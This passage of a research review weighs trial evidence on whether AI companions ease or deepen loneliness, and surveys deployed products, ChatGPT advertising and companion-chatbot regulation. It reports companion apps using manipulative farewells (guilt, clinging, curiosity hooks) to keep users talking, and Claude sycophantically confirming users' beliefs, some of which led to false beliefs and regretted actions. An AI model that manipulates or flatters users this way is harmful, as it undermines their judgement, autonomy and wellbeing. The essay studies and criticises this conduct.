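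Warmth also raised participants' ratings of how personalised the AI was, by 13 points among those whose AI had no memory. The newcomer might likewise feel that an assistant understands her because of its tone rather than anything it has stored about her.

This is some evidence against the idea that attachment comes from the AI's knowledge of a person. It is weaker evidence about Human and Watkins's threat, because nobody had instructed the model to work out what people needed or to use that against them. Half the participants also spent the month discussing policy, from which the AI would have learned little about their needs. Each week the AI also tried to influence participants' views on moral dilemmas, their willingness to donate part of a £5 bonus, and their willingness to stay in the study. Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results separately. If the model with memory was more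 persuasive in those tasks, that would support Human and Watkins far better than any result about attachment.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, they report no significant effect of these conditions on any of the four measures.

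People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and not the amount of use, so the experiment doesn't show that heavier use caused those outcomes. The newcomer, for example, probably talks to her assistant more in weeks when her sister doesn't phone. If researchers found that she was lonelier in those weeks, they could not conclude that the assistant was responsible.

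Following people for longer helps only a little in establishing whether AI companionship causes loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and such use predicted later loneliness, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The order of events makes it less likely that earlier loneliness explains the whole link. But if the newcomer moves in March, starts talking to her assistant in April and is lonelier by June because the excitement of a new city has worn off, her use of AI would predict her loneliness although the move caused both. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report that sustained AI companionship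 predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This mechanism is plausible, but the finding could have the same weakness.

### Evidence that companions reduce loneliness

The best-known results in favour of AI companions are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). In one study, people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and reported their loneliness before and after each conversation. Loneliness fell after the conversation every day, and on four of the seven days participants were then significantly less lonely than a control group.

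Other comparisons suggest that the effect is more than distraction. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant that only did tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

The relief might be brief, though. The researchers measured it straight after each conversation, and loneliness also fell in the control group over the week. They analysed only people who completed all seven days, so anyone who dropped out because they found the chatbot tiresome would have been excluded. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they limit their claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day or a week.

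Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, ran a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students, who were in much the same position as the newcomer. Each student exchanged daily messages with either a supportive chatbot called Sam or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

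The comparison with a fellow student was not entirely fair because, as the review points out, the paired students had first met briefly in person. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered previous days. The students' meeting does not explain why Sam did no better than writing a sentence in a journal, and a lack of memory would explain it only if it made a chatbot much worse company.

Some longer results are more favourable. The review describes a six-week study in which college students who used an AI companion designed for wellness improved in emotional and general well-being, compared with students who did not receive it. A companion that aims to help people manage their lives may work differently from one that only offers company. A pilot programme in New York also reported less loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. That result is hard to interpret on its own,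 because people often join such programmes at a bad time and would have felt better later anyway.

### Larger trials from 2026

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked about half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and reported more depressive feelings.

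*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a trial of 12,365 people. Those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. They seem to have still felt a need for company that the conversations didn't meet. If they had wrongly believed that they had enough company, they would have reported less loneliness.

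The trial had enough participants to detect changes too small for any one of them to notice, but it cannot show that AI in particular caused them. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong people's brooding on their problems and make them a little less inclined to go out. Writing about those problems in a diary every day for a month might do the same. A control group who kept such a diary would have settled whether AI was responsible.

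The result is compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' findings. A woman could feel less lonely after each of 28 conversations and still be lonelier at the end of the month if several of those conversations had replaced dinner with a friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer versions of the AI also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the weeks and did not extend to their general emotional health.

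In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

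Most of these people were not using ChatGPT for company, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. But someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ring her mother, who provides company along with the recipe. In Max-Neef's terms, the phone call is a synergic satisfier and the chatbot's answer is a singular one. About 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Using an assistant even for practical tasks can thus leave a need for company less well met, and users may not connect the two.

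At the later follow-up, the two-week group also reported more autonomy and competence, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference was clear at the end of the two weeks without AI. The later differences would fit the worry that AI gives people only a shallow sense of competence, but given the delay, people may simply have felt proud of having managed without it.

The effects were much smaller than the 0.3 standard deviations the researchers had designed the trial to detect, so another trial could easily find no effect. Participants knew which group they were in. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the researchers adjusted for this. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it.

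### Which explanations each design can exclude

Attachment to an AI companion has at least three possible explanations: the AI created it, lonely people sought the AI out, or the AI met a real need. The table shows how well each main study can distinguish between these explanations.

| Study | Lonely people sought it out | The AI created the attachment | The AI met a need for company |
|---|---|---|---|
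| Kirk and colleagues | Excluded as the reason for differences between versions | Supported, since warmth increased attachment | Not excluded, because everyone talked to an AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Excluded for the assigned conditions, but not for heavy use | No sign that voice or topic increased dependence | Not excluded, because everyone used a chatbot |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Largely excluded, apart from any effect of dropout | Not tested | Supported for the time just after a conversation |
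| Li and colleagues | Excluded | Not tested | Evidence against any benefit beyond that of a short journal entry |
| Fréget and colleagues | Excluded | Not tested | Evidence against, on average, for people asked to use it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Excluded | Not tested | Evidence against an overall benefit, though few used AI for company |
| Folk and Dunn | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

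An explanation ruled out within a trial may still hold outside it. Lonely people do seek out chatbots, and a warm chatbot can then make them more attached, so both explanations could be true of the same person. A person can also be attached to a chatbot that meets a need, as people are to their friends.

Assigning people to have a personal conversation with an AI every day can also displace time with other people. A man with a busy social life may skip dinner with friends to fit it in, while a lonely newcomer with a free evening wouldn't have to cancel plans. The average result could show harm even if the AI helped her. Researchers could study people like her by recruiting lonely adults who already want an AI companion, giving it to half of them immediately and the rest after three months.

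Even that trial would not show whether the AI had changed anyone's view of a need unless participants were asked about it. These studies measured attachment, loneliness and, in Zhao and colleagues' case, how far people felt their psychological needs were met. None of them reports whether participants changed their minds about how much human company they need. A participant's loneliness score could fall because she had found company or because she had lowered her standard, and the two would look the same in the results.

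## Evidence from AI products in use

Trials show how a chatbot affects people who agree to join a study, but not how often ordinary products influence their users in similar ways. Companies have the conversation records needed to find out, but seldom publish anything about them. Outsiders can test the products, read leaked documents, or rely on what companies say about their own systems.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

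The largest published analysis comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might "disempower" someone. They defined this as making the person's beliefs less accurate, or making their value judgements or actions less consistent with their own values.

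In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment even though they care more about the forest. Or it could write a public comment for them that doesn't express their opinion.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's deeper values from a transcript, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

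| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

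Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Personal subjects carried much more risk. In the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, though a chart in Anthropic's own summary shows about 9.5%. The rate for software development was below 1%.

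The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe would pass. Moderate potential for distorted actions was about 50 times as common as severe potential, so misrating 2% of the moderate cases as severe would account for all the severe ones. The severe rates for beliefs and value judgements are less sensitive to such errors, because the model would have to misrate a much larger share of moderate cases to produce them.

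Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Potential for disempowerment was generally more common in conversations where these factors were more severe.

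The correlation between vulnerability and potential harm doesn't show that Claude used what it knew about anyone's needs to influence them, though it might seem to support Human and Watkins because vulnerable people often have urgent unmet needs. People in a crisis also ask for more advice about personal decisions, which gives a chatbot more opportunities to go wrong. In addition, the same model rated both vulnerability and potential harm, so signs of distress might have affected both ratings.

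### When users ask for the influence

Many users invited the influence by asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Anthropic concludes that these people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it instead of redirecting them.

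This suggests that redefinition could happen in a way Human and Watkins don't describe. The newcomer might write, "Maybe I'm just someone who needs quiet", and her assistant might reply, "Exactly. You've always known that about yourself." She came up with the idea herself, perhaps because she was nervous about a dinner invitation, and the assistant only removed her doubts. She would be as mistaken about her need as if the assistant had suggested the idea, and more likely to regard it as her own.

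The analysis can't show how often this happens, because it had no category for needs. The newcomer's exchange might count as a distorted belief about herself or a distorted judgement about what to prioritise. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so if she turned down a dinner the following week after accurate advice about noisy restaurants, they would probably have rated that conversation "none".

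They did find some signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted to partners or relatives and then written things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

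Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often with regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know anything had gone wrong. An assistant that convinced the newcomer she already had enough company might get a good rating for the same reason.

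Approval from users affects a chatbot only if developers train on it or on something similar. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies with the highest scores didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The preference model therefore didn't favor such replies, although users seemed to like them, but training Claude with it would have done little to make them less common.

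Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Companion apps often earn more from advertising, subscriptions or extra features when people use them longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when someone tries to leave. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%.

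The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked 200 replies from each app for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which brings the rate for all 1,200 replies down to 31%. The paper's abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote them.

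The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions said they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These were products sold to the public, and the researchers had not told them to manipulate anyone, unlike the chatbots in most experiments on hidden aims.

The audit doesn't show who, if anyone, intended this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and at least some such characters are created by users, not the company. A character who grabs the user by the arm might be possessive because fans of romantic fiction like possessive characters. The audit found none of this behavior in Flourish, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its incentives.

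### Curiosity and anger keep people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye, received a randomly assigned reply, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
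| Hinting that she had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Saying that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Saying that she needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The most effective reply increased the number of messages by roughly that much, but it increased time spent about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. That delay is annoying rather than serious for someone trying to go to bed. It could matter more if it happened every night, which the experiment didn't test.

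Curiosity explained much of the effect of Jessie's hint that she had more to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, perhaps to tell her off, but not why they stayed longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring Jessie.

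Jessie gave everyone the same manipulative replies, so the replies required no knowledge of anyone's needs. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This shows that a chatbot can delay people without knowing much about them, though ten extra minutes is far shorter than the newcomer's five months.

Most of these tactics pressure people or make them curious, without changing their beliefs about what they need. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say comes closest to a conditional offer, because people had to stay to hear it, but it appealed to a passing want. A companion that told a lonely user "I'll be here tomorrow only if you stay tonight" would be making a conditional offer that appealed to a need.

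A last experiment asked 1,137 people how they would react if a companion app responded like this. Holding the user back and saying that the companion needed them made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint, which had been the most effective tactic, had neither effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Competition between apps might therefore discourage companies from making clingy companions, but not from using the hint.

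### Facebook and teenagers who "need a confidence boost"

In May 2017, The Australian newspaper reported on a confidential document that Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, the document said that Facebook could tell from the activity of young people, some only 14, when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and could identify moments when they "need a confidence boost".

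Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous, aggregated data, and had never been used to target ads. It also admitted that the researcher had not followed its review process. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had shared information about people's emotional states with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her account.

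The newspaper's report and Facebook's denial could both be accurate, since a company can boast about knowledge that it doesn't let advertisers use. But Facebook's denial that it targeted individuals doesn't rule out advertising based on teenagers' moods. If aggregated data showed that teenagers felt worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could run a campaign then without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

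If an advertiser had offered clothes or make-up to a teenager at a moment of low confidence, this would have resembled a swap of satisfiers. She would already have felt the need for confidence, so the advertiser would only have had to persuade her that a purchase would help. The document suggests that somebody at Facebook thought a client would value knowing about such moments, which is some evidence of commercial intent. It doesn't show that anyone used this knowledge to target advertisements, or that doing so would have made them more effective.

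### Replika's users lose a feature

Replika allowed paying users to have romantic and sexual conversations with a companion. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. In February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role play. Many users said their companion's personality had changed overnight, and De Freitas and colleagues describe their reactions as similar to grief.

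Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka that month to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka said the change was for safety. In March, after users complained, it restored the old version for people who had joined before February. The authority later fined Luka €5 million for breaching data protection law, not for manipulation.

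Luka's removal of the feature is relevant to conditional offers because it shows how much power a company can have over people who rely on its product. A user who had spent two years with one companion could not replace it by downloading another app. If Luka had demanded a higher price or more personal data before restoring the companion, many users would have found it hard to refuse. But removing the feature wasn't itself an attempt to change anyone's beliefs about their needs, and nothing suggests that Luka did it to exploit users' attachment.

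Users' grief shows that they were attached to their AI companions, but it doesn't show that the companions met a need for company, because someone can also grieve for a companion that has gradually replaced all their friends.

### A market in people's intentions

In *Beware the Intention Economy*, published in December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn predicted a market in people's plans, similar to the one in which websites already sell companies people's attention. According to the University of Cambridge, they expected AI assistants to infer people's intentions from conversation, influence those intentions early, and sell access to them, sometimes before people had made up their minds. In their example, an assistant says, "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?" A cinema would have paid for the suggestion, and the assistant would have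 tailored the wording to the user.

Chaudhary and Penn called this market more an aspiration than a reality. *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, only partly accepts that it would be new, because Vance Packard described how businesses and politicians manipulate people's desires in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957. The cinema example does go beyond ordinary advertising, though, because the assistant has detected a need for rest and presents a film as the remedy, when an early night might be better.

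OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some users in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims to reach $100 billion a year by 2030.

OpenAI's engineers have explained how ChatGPT selects advertisements. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for suitable products. Software then retrieves and scores matching advertisements, and an auction determines the winner and the price. In the engineers' example, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator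 might search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two.

| Part of the forecast | What is known about ChatGPT in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI infers intentions that people have not stated | Yes, the orchestrator does this |
| Companies bid for access to those intentions | Yes, but advertisers see only overall results, not conversations or queries |
| The system uses a long-term record of the person | Yes, if personalised advertising is on, though OpenAI excludes sensitive information |
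| The assistant steers its answers to suit advertisers | OpenAI says it does not |
| The assistant words each offer to suit the person's psychology | No public evidence |

The first three parts of the forecast have therefore largely come true, at least in outline. The last two, which are closer to manipulation, remain undocumented. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the orchestrator works separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says it doesn't use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer, and that it keeps them out of sensitive conversations, such as those about a user's own mental health.

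Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. One independent blogger captured the data passing between ChatGPT and users' phones and published the results in *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*. One account received six advertisements in six conversations, each related to the subject of the conversation. A conversation about sightseeing in Beijing produced an offer to deliver Chinese food, which suggests that the system didn't always identify what people intended, let alone what they needed. The blogger found no evidence on whether past conversations were used to choose advertisements. To check whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers, researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and count how often ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products to each.

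### How advertisers could use a chatbot's memory

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT users must opt in to personalised advertisements. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) says that they must, while Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* describes personalisation as on by default. The rules may vary between countries, since OpenAI does not initially offer personalised advertising in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. A settings panel from February 2026 had a separate option to let past conversations influence advertisements, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026).

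Suppose the newcomer uses a free assistant that works like this and asks what to do on Tuesday evening. It recommends the choir. Below the answer, a labelled advertisement offers her a month of films at home, because the system has recorded that groups make her nervous. The offer is truthful and the assistant's advice is good, but the advertisement gives her an easy alternative to the company she needs. The system would have used what it knows about her to choose what to show her, without having to make a persuasive argument. OpenAI's ban on advertisements in conversations about a user's own mental health might prevent this if its software classifies loneliness as a mental health problem.

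According to AdExchanger, OpenAI trains the orchestrator to consider an advertisement's value to the user before its value to the advertiser. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI decides what counts as value. A film subscription that the newcomer buys and enjoys could easily count as valuable to her even if it leads her to see fewer people.

Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI executive, told an advertising conference that knowing who a person is matters less than knowing what they are trying to do. This fits the finding that personal profiles add little to political persuasion. But OpenAI promises not to give advertisers users' personal data, so it has a commercial reason to say advertisers don't need it. It has also started letting advertisers target particular people by email address or phone number, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*.

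In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement (described in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The advertiser chooses what information its agent relies on. Users know that a company is sponsoring the conversation, so the commercial aim isn't hidden. But conversations with AI are more persuasive than written messages, and an agent that asks what someone is struggling with could learn of a need they would never have typed into a search engine.

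### Rules for companion services in China and California

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. China and California have instead made rules for the everyday design of companion services.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and rules on these services took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users that they were talking to AI, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Regulators may have changed these provisions before adopting the rules, so the draft is better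 evidence of their concerns than of companies' current obligations.

One provision of the draft almost directly addresses the tactics in the farewell study. It would require emotional companionship services to provide an easy way to leave and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by pressing a button or by saying so. A companion that replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably not comply.

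The draft's requirement to detect dependence is more awkward, because a company would have to monitor users' emotions and reliance on the product, and could use what it learns to manipulate them. It might use a record of which users are becoming dependent to suggest that they phone a friend, or to decide whom to charge more. The rule therefore needs strict limits on what else the company may do with the information.

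California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Trials of AI companionship have been testing whether chatbots can meet those needs. A general assistant with a memory could fall within the definition, though the law exempts some products, such as bots used only for customer service.

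Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and must have procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

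An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law therefore does little about manipulation of adults who know they are talking to AI. The newcomer has known for five months that she is talking to AI, so telling her again would not help her judge whether she needs quiet.
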